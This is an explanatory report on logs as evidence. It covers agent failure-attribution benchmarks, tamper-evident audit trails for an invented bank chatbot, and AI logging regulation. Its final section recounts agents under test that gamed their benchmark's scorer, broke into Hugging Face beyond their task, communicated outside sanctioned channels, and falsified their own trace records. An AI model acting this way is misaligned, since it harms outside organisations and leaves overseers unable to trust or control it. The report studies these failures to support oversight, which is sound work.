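Who&When is a test that uses failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. The model has to name the agent responsible and the decisive step, which *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best method in the original study named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Naming the agent is much easier, since there may be four agents and fifty steps to choose from.

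The table compares the original results with newer ones. For Who&When, it gives the share of cases where the method found the right step.

| Test | Original study, 2025 | Simple method, tested in 2026 | Best new result, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL, GAIA traces | 18.3% | 22% | 44% |
| TRAIL, SWE-bench traces | 5.0% | 4% | 10% |
| Who&When, automatically generated systems | 25.5% | 10.6–20.6% | 45.4% |
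| Who&When, hand-built systems | 8.8% | 9.2–16.1% | 33.3% |

The newer TRAIL figures come from *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026). When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read each trace in one go, it did little better than Gemini 2.5 Pro had. The paper's own system, Sauron, got the best results using the same model. Sauron searches the trace piece by piece and proposes claims, each with a pointer to its source. A separate check then retrieves the source and rejects the claim if the source does not support it. For example, the check would reject a claim that the museum's website gave a price of €12.

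*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports the results on Who&When of the simple method of having a language model go through the log step by step. *ReCast* (2026), a system trained specifically to recognise the steps where failures begin, has the best results.

Small differences between these figures mean little because Sanayei and colleagues changed how they match locations and studies don't all calculate accuracy the same way. For TRAIL, Sanayei's team measures the share of real errors that a system finds, while *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) measures the share of reported errors that are real. If a trace contains ten errors and a system reports four, three of them correctly, it scores 30% by the first method and 75% by the second.

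*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a different problem with tests like Who&When. If the decisive step tends to come at a similar point in many logs, a program can score well by always guessing that point without reading the logs. The paper therefore measures how much better a method does than such guesses. It also cites doubts from other studies about whether a failure usually has one decisive step.

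Even the best of these systems misses more than half of the errors or decisive steps, so a bank shouldn't take a report with no flagged errors as evidence that nothing went wrong. Vineis and colleagues give their language model the narrower task of deciding whether the trace supports particular requirements, but TRAIL suggests that long traces will be difficult for it too.

Automated diagnosis is more useful for finding patterns across many failures than for explaining a single one. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), the original study of Who&When, all three methods correctly identified which agent caused the most failures across the hand-built systems' logs, although they were often wrong about individual cases. A bank could use such results to decide which part of its system to repair first, but not to tell a customer what went wrong with her application.

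### What a faithful report leaves open

The labels that Vineis and colleagues use do not show whether an answer is correct. An "Externally Grounded" answer can be wrong because the museum's website lists an outdated price, and an agent that guesses €12 can happen to be right even though its answer is labelled "Ungrounded". The method also covers only what the trace contains. If a company doesn't record what its tools return, an agent that found the price on the website will look just like one that made it up.

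Access to the agent's finished work helps with some of these cases. Sauron can inspect the files and data an agent leaves behind as well as its trace. Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in records of an agent working as a personal assistant, and Sauron detected 97% of them while raising false alarms on 2% of the clean records. In some of the faulty records, the agent's action had not changed the data it was supposed to change, as in the failed pizza order. Sauron separated these perfectly from the clean records. Two other systems had the full trace but flagged clean records more often than these faulty ones. The researchers designed the faults themselves and used a single agent, so Sauron may do worse on other faults or agents.

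Neither the trace nor the finished work shows why the model chose its answer. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from steps that influenced it. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and it can also support an answer that the agent got elsewhere. For example, an agent might fetch a page that lists a price of €12 but take the figure from its training data. The trace would look the same as if the agent had relied on the page, and the agent's explanation may be as unreliable as the chains of thought that left out a hint. To test whether the agent relied on the page, someone could change the listed price to €15 and run the agent several more times. If it kept answering €12, the page supported the original answer but did not determine it.

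## A complaint about a bank's chatbot: when logs count as audit evidence

A trace covers a single run. When a customer complains about an AI system, investigators also need to know how the company set the system up and who approved it. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) illustrate this with an invented case. A bank runs an assistant called BankGPT that explains mortgages to customers, estimates what they can afford and directs them to the right staff. Loan officers still make the lending decisions. One customer follows the assistant's guidance, but the bank's underwriters, who assess the risk of each loan, later tell her that the mortgage it recommended does not suit her income and risk profile.

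The bank had built BankGPT from another company's language model, which it trained further on old customer-service transcripts and its own mortgage policies. Engineers wrote prompt templates (standing instructions that the software sends with each question), connected the assistant to a catalogue of current rates and eligibility rules, and released it to some customers. The bad advice could have come from any of these steps.

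### What the reviewers have to reconstruct

The table lists the records that the bank's reviewers need and whether they would find them in an ordinary trace of the conversation.

| Question | Record that answers it | In the trace? |
|---|---|---|
| What did the customer ask, and what did BankGPT answer? | The messages | Only if the bank chose to record them |
| Which version answered? | The model's version number | Usually |
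| Which instructions and settings applied? | The prompt template and settings in force | Partly |
| Which rates and eligibility rules did it use? | What the catalogue returned | Only if the bank chose to record it |
| Which customers were meant to have access? | The release settings | No |
| Who approved this version, and for what? | The approval and its conditions | No |
| How had it done in tests? | The test results at approval | No |
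| Had anyone changed it in a hurry? | Emergency fixes and who authorised them | No |
| Did the mortgage suit her? | The underwriters' file | No |

Many organisations have most of these records, but Ojewale and colleagues point out that the records are often scattered across engineering tools, configuration files and email threads. They propose an audit trail, a lasting record that links what a system did to its versions, settings, approvals and the people responsible. Software adds technical events automatically, and staff add their decisions, including approvals and "risk waivers", which permit a departure from the usual controls for a limited time or purpose. Every entry carries identifiers such as the model's version number, so a reviewer can find all the entries about one version and put them in order.

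For the customer's complaint, the result might look like this (the details are invented):

- On 3 March the risk committee approves version 12 for general mortgage questions, on condition that it does not recommend a particular product.
- On 10 March version 12 goes live for 5% of the bank's app users, with prompt template 6.
- On 17 March an engineer replaces it with template 7 as an emergency fix. Template 7 tells the assistant to suggest the best-matching product.
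- On 19 March the customer asks BankGPT about mortgages.
- On 24 March the committee approves template 7.

A reviewer can establish from these entries that BankGPT ran for a week on unapproved instructions that broke the committee's condition, and that the customer's conversation took place that week. A trace of the conversation might contain the text of template 7, but not the condition it broke.

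The bank may also need to record what people did with the assistant's answers. In a second invented case, Ojewale and colleagues describe a hospital system that drafts doctors' notes and may have caused delays in follow-up care. Its reviewers need to know how often doctors accepted a draft almost unchanged. If a loan officer saw BankGPT's recommendation before the customer applied and left it unchanged, the bank has a problem with its staff as well as its software.

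### A chain of three records

The engineer who installed template 7 might want to change the record afterwards. If the record is tamper-evident, people can detect the change. A common method uses a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and almost any change to the text gives a different one. In a hash chain, the program calculates each record's hash from that record and the previous record's hash.

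Real hashes are too complicated to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy rule that multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the number in the new record and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from an agreed value of 10.

| Record | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Committee approves version 12 | 12 | 3 × 10 + 12 = 42 | 42 |
| 2. Engineer switches on template 7 | 7 | 3 × 42 + 7 = 133 | 33 |
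| 3. BankGPT answers conversation 51 | 51 | 3 × 33 + 51 = 150 | 50 |

Suppose the engineer changes "template 7" to "template 6" in record 2. A reviewer who repeats the calculation gets 3 × 42 + 6 = 132, whose last two digits are 32, but the record lists 33. The engineer could replace 33 with 32, but then record 3 would no longer match, because 3 × 32 + 51 = 147 gives 47 and record 3 lists 50. To hide one change, he has to recalculate every later record.

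The toy rule is easy to cheat, since "template 107" gives the same hash as "template 7". Ojewale and colleagues' demonstration software uses SHA-256, a standard method that produces 256-bit hashes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. The software also includes a program that recalculates the whole chain and reports where the first mismatch occurs.

### What an intact chain leaves unproved

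A chain protects a record once it is written, whether or not the record is true. If the software logged template 6 while the server was using template 7, the false entry would pass every check, and so would the income agent's comment that all three payslips were available.

An intact chain can't show that the record is complete either. If the bank's software never logged the customer's conversation, the chain has no gap where it should have been. A reviewer can look for such omissions only by comparing the trail with another record. For example, if the model's supplier bills the bank for 10,000 calls in a week and the trail contains 9,940, the bank has to account for the other 60.

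Deleting the latest records also leaves no mismatch. Without record 3, the first two records in the table still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that checking the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, but the check can rule out truncation only if the reviewer knows from another source how the trail ended.

The most serious weakness is that whoever controls the whole trail can rebuild it. If the engineer changes record 2 and recalculates both later hashes, the new chain is as consistent as the original. This takes a minute by hand for three records, and a computer could do it quickly for millions.

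The remedy is for the bank to send its latest hash to someone outside the bank. If it had sent the number 50 to an independent timestamping service on 19 March, anyone could later see that a chain ending in 47 is not the one that existed that day. The service needs only the hash, not the bank's records. How often the bank does this also matters, because if it sends a hash every midnight, the engineer has until midnight to rewrite that day's entries undetected.

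A digital signature proves that the holder of a secret key approved a particular text. If the bank holds the key, it can sign the rebuilt chain as easily as the original, but it can't forge its supplier's signature. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that companies exchange signed references to their own records, along with a few non-confidential details such as a model's version. The bank could then prove which release its supplier said it was providing, without either company having to show the other its full logs.

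The customer could also hold independent evidence. If the bank emails her a transcript at the end of each conversation, it can't later change its own copy without risking that she will produce hers.

### How rarely tracing systems describe such protection

Researchers who study agents have paid little attention to this problem. In their 2026 survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, Wang and colleagues distinguish records that are merely logged from those that are also tamper-evident or attested, meaning that there is evidence beyond the holder's word that they are genuine. They compared descriptions of systems that record agents' runs and found none that reported tamper evidence, signing or attestation. Anyone relying on a trace from such a system therefore has to trust the organisation that holds it.

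The finding is based on what the descriptions report, so some of the systems may have protections that their developers didn't mention. Wang and colleagues found the works by following citations from 15 starting points and judged them without an independent second reviewer. They warn that their collection is not exhaustive. A bank may also keep its logs in storage that prevents changes, whatever tracing software it uses, so a reviewer should ask whether it does.

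An unprotected log is usually good enough for an engineer looking for a fault in her own system, because she has no reason to falsify it. In a dispute, the log is evidence about the bank's own conduct, so the bank may have a reason to alter it.

### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

Financial auditors have long had to judge records kept by the organisation they are examining. Two standards for doing this are International Standard on Auditing 500 (ISA 500), which many countries use, and AS 1105 from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Both require "sufficient appropriate" evidence. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. The standards apply to audits of financial statements, not to chatbot complaints, but their tests work well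 for the bank's trail.

The trail's relevance depends on what the reviewer wants to establish. It is highly relevant to whether anyone had approved template 7, but has little bearing on whether the customer could afford the mortgage. To judge that, the reviewer needs the customer's income and the underwriters' assessment.

Both standards generally treat evidence as more reliable when it comes from independent sources rather than from within the company, and when auditors obtain it directly. Internal records are more reliable if the company has effective controls over them. A hash chain with copies stored outside the bank is one such control, although it only guards against later changes. The standards also treat original documents as more reliable than copies and conversions. The web version of *AI in audit* (2025), by the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), illustrates why with a warning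 that an AI tool converted it from a PDF, that no person has verified the result, and that readers should treat the PDF as the official version.

More evidence of the same kind can't make up for poor quality. If the logging software records the wrong template, collecting more of its entries doesn't make the evidence more reliable.

An auditor who relies on information from the company therefore has to consider whether it is accurate and complete. To test accuracy, she could pick 25 conversations from the trail and check each against the server's records of what it was running. A sample from the trail can't reveal missing conversations, so to test completeness she could start elsewhere, for instance with 25 emails in which customers mention the assistant, and look for the matching entries in the trail.

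By these standards, the bank's trail could be strong evidence that a certain version was live on 19 March and that nobody had approved its instructions. A trace exported after the complaint, with no protection and nothing to compare it with, would be much weaker. Auditors could still consider it, but they would want support from another source before relying on it.

### What the UK's audit regulator asks of auditors' own tools

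The FRC's guidance deals with AI tools that auditors use in their work, not with their clients' chatbots. Even so, the records it asks for resemble the bank's list. According to the FRC, an audit file may need to include:

- what the tool does and why the team used it
- the version of the tool and the model
- any settings the team changed, and the data or prompts it entered
- evidence that the firm had approved the tool for that audit
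- how the team used the results

The guidance is not binding, and it discourages auditors from documenting too much. If a team checks everything a language model produces against the cited sources, it may need to record less about the model. A firm that blocks access to every version except the latest approved one can document that control centrally instead of noting the version number in each file. BankGPT's owners could learn from this, because a control that stopped unapproved templates from going live would have prevented the problem that the trail recorded.

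The FRC also asks in its guidance for tools to be "appropriately explainable", and how explainable depends on how auditors use the tool. The FRC uses "explainability" to mean how well people can understand a tool's behaviour or decisions, so a firm need not reveal the model's inner workings. It accepts approximate explanations of how inputs affect outputs, including those from SHAP and LIME.

An invented example in the guidance shows why this can be reasonable. An auditor's tool flags some entries in a shop's ledger because their values are unusual for their description and posting time. The audit team finds that the values are correct, then considers whether the unflagged entries with the same description might be the odd ones. Those entries turn out to be genuine transactions with the wrong descriptions. The team used the tool's explanation to decide where to look, but based its conclusion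 on what it found there. A customer who receives an approximate explanation usually can't investigate in this way, so the explanation is less useful to her.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) extends this to language models and agents. It suggests that a tool could show its chain of thought and references to the information it considered alongside its answer, so that auditors don't misinterpret the result. The references are probably more valuable than the chain of thought, because an auditor can look them up, whereas models often leave out a hint that changed their answer.

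In the FRC's examples, auditors don't rely on the model's account alone. In one, a language model summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings, and the auditor still has to read the minutes. In another, an AI tool selects contracts with a higher risk of misstated revenue. Nobody checks every selection, but the firm tests the tool beforehand and auditors then examine the selected contracts themselves. If auditors rely on a tool's output as evidence, they have to consider the quantity and quality of all the evidence they have obtained, not just how reliable the output is.

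### Logging duties in the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article lists specific details to record only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Those logs must include the time of each use and the people who verified the result.

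Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and offers it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, which uses the system in its work. A bank that builds its own assistant may be both provider and deployer. Financial institutions subject to EU internal governance rules keep these logs with the other records that financial services law requires.

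A customer may learn that her mortgage is unsuitable only when her interest rate rises years later, and by then a company that kept logs for only the six-month minimum would have no logs to show her. Article 12 also doesn't require a hash chain or any other particular protection against tampering. The Act's separate requirements for technical documentation and quality management cover some of what the trail would record about tests and approvals.

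It is unclear whether the Act's logging rules would cover BankGPT. The list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness. An assistant that only explains mortgages probably does not do that, but BankGPT also estimates what customers can afford, and a regulator could well see this as part of such an assessment. A bank that adds this feature may therefore change its legal duties.

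The Omnibus postponed Article 12 and other requirements to December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Articles 19 and 26 concern the logs that high-risk systems generate, so they will have little practical effect before those dates. None of the three articles gives the customer a right to see the logs, but Article 86 entitles some people to an explanation.

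### What financial supervisors ask for

Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), gives more detail about approvals in *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers federally supervised banks, insurers and trust companies. The guideline defines a model broadly enough to include AI systems like BankGPT.

For every model it identifies, an institution should record a name and description, the owner, the developer, the origin and a risk rating. If the risk is more than negligible, it should also record these details, among others:

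- the version and the date it went live
- who reviewed it and who approved it
- the data sources and any other models or systems it depends on
- the approved uses and known limitations
- the dates of the last and next reviews

Reviewers could use this inventory to answer several questions that they couldn't answer from a trace of the conversation. But it doesn't contain logs of individual conversations, so they could use it to find out what BankGPT was allowed to do on 19 March, but not what it did.

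The minimum record a bank keeps for a chatbot depends on the chatbot's risk rating. A bank might argue that the risk is negligible because loan officers make the final decisions. If its staff accepted that argument, the minimum record would not include the chatbot's version or who approved it, and the complaint depends on both. OSFI expects banks to have a robust process for approving such exemptions, and it suggests customer impact as one factor in the rating.

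The guideline also says that the explainability an institution requires may vary with a model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers. Institutions had asked for more guidance on explainability and for three years to prepare. OSFI says in its letter about the final version that it added such guidance for each stage of a model's life and revised the starting date.

Securities regulators have proposed combining both kinds of record. On 25 May 2026 their international body, IOSCO, published tools for supervising AI in capital markets. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026), the tools are not binding and cover every type of AI system, including agents. XBRL International's *IOSCO publishes supervisory toolkit for AI regulation* lists inventories of AI systems, logs of AI-generated outcomes and explainability of the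 AI's logic among them. An inventory and outcome logs together would suit the mortgage complaint better than either alone, though a mortgage assistant falls outside capital markets.

Supervisors are still finding out what firms do in practice. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026), IOSCO will next review how firms handle governance, disclosure and recordkeeping for AI, and its survey for that review ran until 26 June.

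### Whether a full trace explains the advice

For some complaints, a complete trace nearly explains why BankGPT recommended the mortgage, as a company that sells tracing software might tell the bank. Suppose the catalogue listed a minimum income of €30,000 when the real minimum was €50,000, and BankGPT told the customer that her €38,000 was enough. A reviewer who sees the wrong figure in the trace has very likely found the cause, and the bank can correct the catalogue.

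But if the catalogue returned the correct minimum and BankGPT recommended the product anyway, the trace shows the model's input and output but not why one led to the other. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that the audit trail they propose establishes the order of events without explaining what caused them. The bank would still have to analyse its logs and interview staff to understand the advice.

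Wang and colleagues sort the claims that people base on a trace into three kinds. Software can directly record that an agent called the catalogue and received a result. A person or program has to infer that the result changed the agent's answer, usually by running the agent again under altered conditions. If the only support is the agent's own statement that it relied on the catalogue, the claim is a declaration, which Wang and colleagues consider the weakest kind. A supplier's chart may show all three as identical arrows, so a reviewer should ask how the software arrived at each one.

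The bank could test its suspicion about template 7 by rerunning the customer's conversation 50 times with template 6 and 50 times with template 7, leaving everything else unchanged. If BankGPT recommended the unsuitable mortgage in 45 runs with template 7 and 4 runs with template 6, the emergency fix would be the likely cause. If the two counts were similar, the bank would have to look for another cause, though template 7 would still have lacked approval.

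Such a test is possible only if the bank still has version 12, both templates and the catalogue as it stood on 19 March. OSFI's guideline recommends keeping retired models and their documentation for a set period. If a bank rents its model, the supplier may have withdrawn it. The FRC mentions a related difficulty for auditors, whose suppliers may update a tool continuously without identifiable version numbers. In that case, the bank could not identify which model to run, even from a perfect log of the model's name.

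Even if the bank proves that template 7 led to the recommendation, it must still decide whether the advice met its duties to the customer and whether to compensate her.

### The costs of keeping and reading the records

Storing the text is the smaller expense. TRAIL's GAIA traces average 287,000 tokens, or roughly 1.1 megabytes of plain text at four characters per token. A million traces of that size a month would take up about 7 terabytes after six months, which fits on one large hard disk. A chatbot's conversations would usually be much shorter. Backups and secure storage add to the cost, but a bank can afford them.

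Reading the traces is far more expensive. At the 30 to 40 minutes per trace that TRAIL's experts needed, reading one trace in a thousand would take 500 to 670 hours a month, or the work of about four full-time employees. Ojewale and colleagues therefore call for software that summarises the records and flags anomalies. Some of this software can be simple and reliable, such as a rule that reports every template that goes live without approval. Software that looks for bad advice in the conversations would probably need a language model, and would have the same weaknesses as the systems that miss most of the errors in long traces.

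The privacy risk is harder to reduce. Customers tell a mortgage assistant about their income, debts, divorces and illnesses. A full log gathers all this in one place, where an employee could misuse it or a thief could steal it. The GDPR bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, which conflicts with an audit trail that nobody may delete from.

Hashes partly solve this problem. The bank can keep the conversations in a separate, well-protected store and put only their hashes in the trail. It can then delete a conversation without breaking the chain. Ojewale and colleagues' software works in much the same way, recording a hash, the response time and, optionally, a short preview for each question and answer.

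If the bank deletes a conversation and keeps only its hash, it can no longer investigate what was said. The hash can confirm that the customer's copy of the transcript is genuine, if every character matches, but nobody can recover the conversation from it. Someone can also guess short answers from their hashes. If the assistant only ever replies "eligible" or "not eligible", anyone who sees the log can hash both phrases and find out which one the customer received. Adding a secret random value to each text before hashing prevents this.

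Logs can affect staff too, because a record of every approval and correction also shows how each employee works. Ojewale and colleagues argue that companies should not use audit trails as an excuse for surveillance. They recommend keeping as little personal content as possible in the logs, limiting who may read them, and recording each time someone reads them.

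## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: outside reviewers working from agent logs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that summer, outside reviewers had to reconstruct the incident from the records of about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

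On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the breach, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). METR evaluates AI models, and Redwood studies AI safety. The page counts come from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Greenblatt's (2026) summary for Redwood, which has the same title as the joint report, repeats its findings, so it adds no separate evidence.

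### What OpenAI supplied

All the records came from OpenAI. It also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read dates from 7 July or later. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, spread over three visits, and received two main sets of records:

- the contents of the message board that the agents had used, about 1.2 million entries
- about 1,300 execution traces, each with the agent's full chain of thought

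The reviewers could ask for more data and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the internal research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they value at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

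### Testing whether the traces were complete

On the first two visits the investigators had only about 285 traces, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they checked the traces against a second record, as an auditor would. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the traces of the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found traces for the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the traces covered roughly 30% of the activity.

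OpenAI invited the investigators back and supplied 1,196 traces, some of which they already had. This time, the set included every trace from the test runs of 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's address. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators matched 93 to the exact actions that produced them and identified the likely author of another six. They conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The traces contain only a bit over 90% of that activity because many have gaps or end early.

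The test can't reveal agents that never used this board, and some agents communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages on the internal system that hosted it. The investigators considered this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully. Both sets of records also came from OpenAI, so comparing them would not expose an agent missing from both. OpenAI attested that the traces were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction.

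### Using models to read the traces

Many of the traces contained millions of tokens. If the average was 3 million, one person reading at the speed of TRAIL's experts would need five to seven hours for each trace and four or five years for all 1,300. By the third visit, the investigators could run up to 400 million tokens a minute through OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, enough to process the whole set in about ten minutes.

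They ran twelve searches of the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol went through every trace in sections and listed the relevant entries, with an explanation and a rating from 1 to 5 for each.
2. AI agents based on the same model read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, and sometimes went back to the traces.
3. These agents wrote up their conclusions and the most notable examples.
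4. The investigators read some of the write-ups and checked selected passages themselves.

The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, more than three people could check in six days. Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of traces. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When an attacking agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code in harmless-sounding terms, the analysis did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

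GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they can't rule this out and doubt they would have detected it. A second reading by another company's model would have been a useful check, at least on the findings that depend most on interpretation.

### Counts and sequence

The counts of messages and files are the best-supported findings because they depend least on interpretation. Agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of fragments. The investigators sorted these with fixed text patterns and reassembled them, which reduced the 1.2 million entries to about 70,000 items. The figure of about 700 attackers is less certain because it comes from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's searches, and the investigators give no error rate for it.

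The traces recorded only roughly when each run started and ended, so to put events in order, the reviewers estimated the times of individual actions from tool outputs that included the current time. To test this method, they hid known times and estimated them from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. One was about nine hours off, and errors may be larger where tool outputs seldom included the time. The order of events over several days is therefore reliable, but two discoveries made minutes apart may be in the wrong order.

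The main message board started late on 8 July. Over the next two days, cheating on the test became the subject of most messages, and the attack on Hugging Face grew rapidly on 11 July. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that GPT-5.6 Sol had classed as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended these runs, but they don't know what it was.

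Hugging Face's own records support parts of this account. The company reported cutting off the attackers on 13 July, the same day the traces show agents losing access. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the login credentials that OpenAI later found among its agents' files, and that the address of an OpenAI system appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. This is stronger evidence than a match between two sets of OpenAI's records because it comes from the organisation the agents attacked.

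### Coordination between agents

One agent's influence on another is unusually easy to see in these records because the investigators could often find who wrote a message, who read it, and what the reader did next. In one case, an agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A second agent objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into helping). The first agent noted the objection in its reasoning and concluded that it should not send the email.

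The traces also helped the investigators tell which agent wrote each message. Any agent could post under any name, and at least one accidentally impersonated another. On their first two visits, the investigators weren't sure that each name belonged to a single agent, and they mistook "PHASEONE", part of an agent's name, for a stage of a project. They corrected this once they could match nearly every message to its author's trace.

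Some agents directed the work of others. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Because the sample is small, the true share of agents that received such work could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents together reached goals that even long-running agents could not have reached alone, and some experiments did require one agent to sacrifice its run while others watched. But the researchers had no comparable run of isolated agents, and they acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

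### How the investigators inferred a motive

A motive here is the purpose that an agent's written reasoning gives for an action. The design of the test helps explain the motives in this case. In ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was running, each agent has to break into a test program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret piece of text called a flag. Some of the tasks are impossible. Agents soon found a way to work out the flags without breaking in, but a research paper about the benchmark led them to expect that the automated scorer would check their traces and fail them for this. OpenAI's scorer did not check the traces, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

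An agent that already has the answer has little reason to steal an answer key, but it may want to learn how the scorer detects cheating. Some agents gave up their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer, which fits this explanation. This shows they cared about the scorer in general, but not that they attacked Hugging Face because of it.

To gather evidence about the attack itself, the investigators had AI agents label the reasons in the traces of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. An attacker could receive several labels.

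| Reason in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These labels do little to separate the two leading explanations, because at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both. The investigators' conclusion therefore depends on a further step, in which an AI agent chose one main motive for each attacker. It chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. If 15 of the 60 agents in the scorer group belonged in the other group, the two would be about equal in size.

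Wijk and colleagues did not have time to inspect the labels in detail and warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The 100 agents all joined in the same hour, so they may not represent the agents that started the attack. One of the attack's most important coordinators considered that it "could retrieve prior agents' hidden logs for exact task", which sounds at least as much like a search for solutions.

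The reasoning text may also leave out what influenced an agent, as the experiments with hints showed. There is still some reason to give it weight here, because agents often wrote openly that the attack was outside their task, and a search for agents planning to disguise their reasoning found none.

The investigators write cautiously that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer, and they give no probability. There is good evidence that this was a common motive, but much weaker evidence that it was the main one.

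### Where the two reports differ

| Question | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents mainly want from Hugging Face? | Information about the scorer | Solutions to their tasks |
| Did agents manage to falsify the logs? | Yes, in at least 96 of about 1,300 traces | Not the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see |
| How many Hugging Face credentials did an agent find on 10 July? | Two that worked | 14 |
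| How many tasks were impossible? | About 30–40%, the benchmark authors' estimate | 22% that no model had ever solved |

OpenAI's account of the motive resembles earlier ones. In July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets and cited Hugging Face's own report on the incident. Actions alone can't establish the motive, because an agent looking for a solution and an agent trying to learn how the scorer works might download the same file. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so their report does not discuss the difference.

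The disagreement about falsified logs matters more to anyone who relies on traces. Agents found a way to run one command while the trace recorded a different one. In one test, a command that should have returned "REAL" appears to have returned "SPOOFTEST". The agents could therefore falsify even a tool's result, which is the kind of line that revealed the missing payslip in the bank's income check. A hash chain would have preserved the false version.

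All the falsified results that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones. Their first search for deception missed the falsification. They found it only on the third visit, and even then their search missed some known cases. OpenAI may be referring to different logs, or only to attempts to deceive its graders, but the published wording doesn't make clear which. According to both reports, the agents mainly tried to deceive automated scorers and seldom tried to deceive people.

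### What a committee or regulator could verify

A parliamentary committee with only the two reports could check some of the arithmetic. The message board's entries by category add up exactly to the stated total of 1,200,597. But Wijk and colleagues count 63,363 messages with a recognised type of content, while the five types they list add up to 70,288. The smaller figure seems to leave out automated logs and coordination messages. Adding the 5,161 files to the larger figure gives 75,449, which fits the headline of more than 70,000. The table for the second completeness test adds up to 101 messages, although the sample had 100. These slips are minor. Such checks can show whether the numbers are consistent, but not whether the records behind them are genuine.

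The committee could not check the number of attackers or their motives, because the full traces are not public. OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish 30 of the more than 100 verbatim excerpts of reasoning in their private report, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The excerpts show what an agent's reasoning looked like, but not how typical it was.

The committee would know even less about OpenAI's own conduct, because the outside investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or planned fixes. OpenAI reports that on 27 June its staff investigated an alert and linked it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A regulator would want to know who received this information and why the tests continued. OpenAI also hired advisers, including the security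 company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, and the committee would need to see their conclusions to know what they had checked.

The investigators' remit also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to training that sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for using improvised ways to communicate. It publishes charts in which some of this behaviour increases during training, but neither report includes outside confirmation of them.

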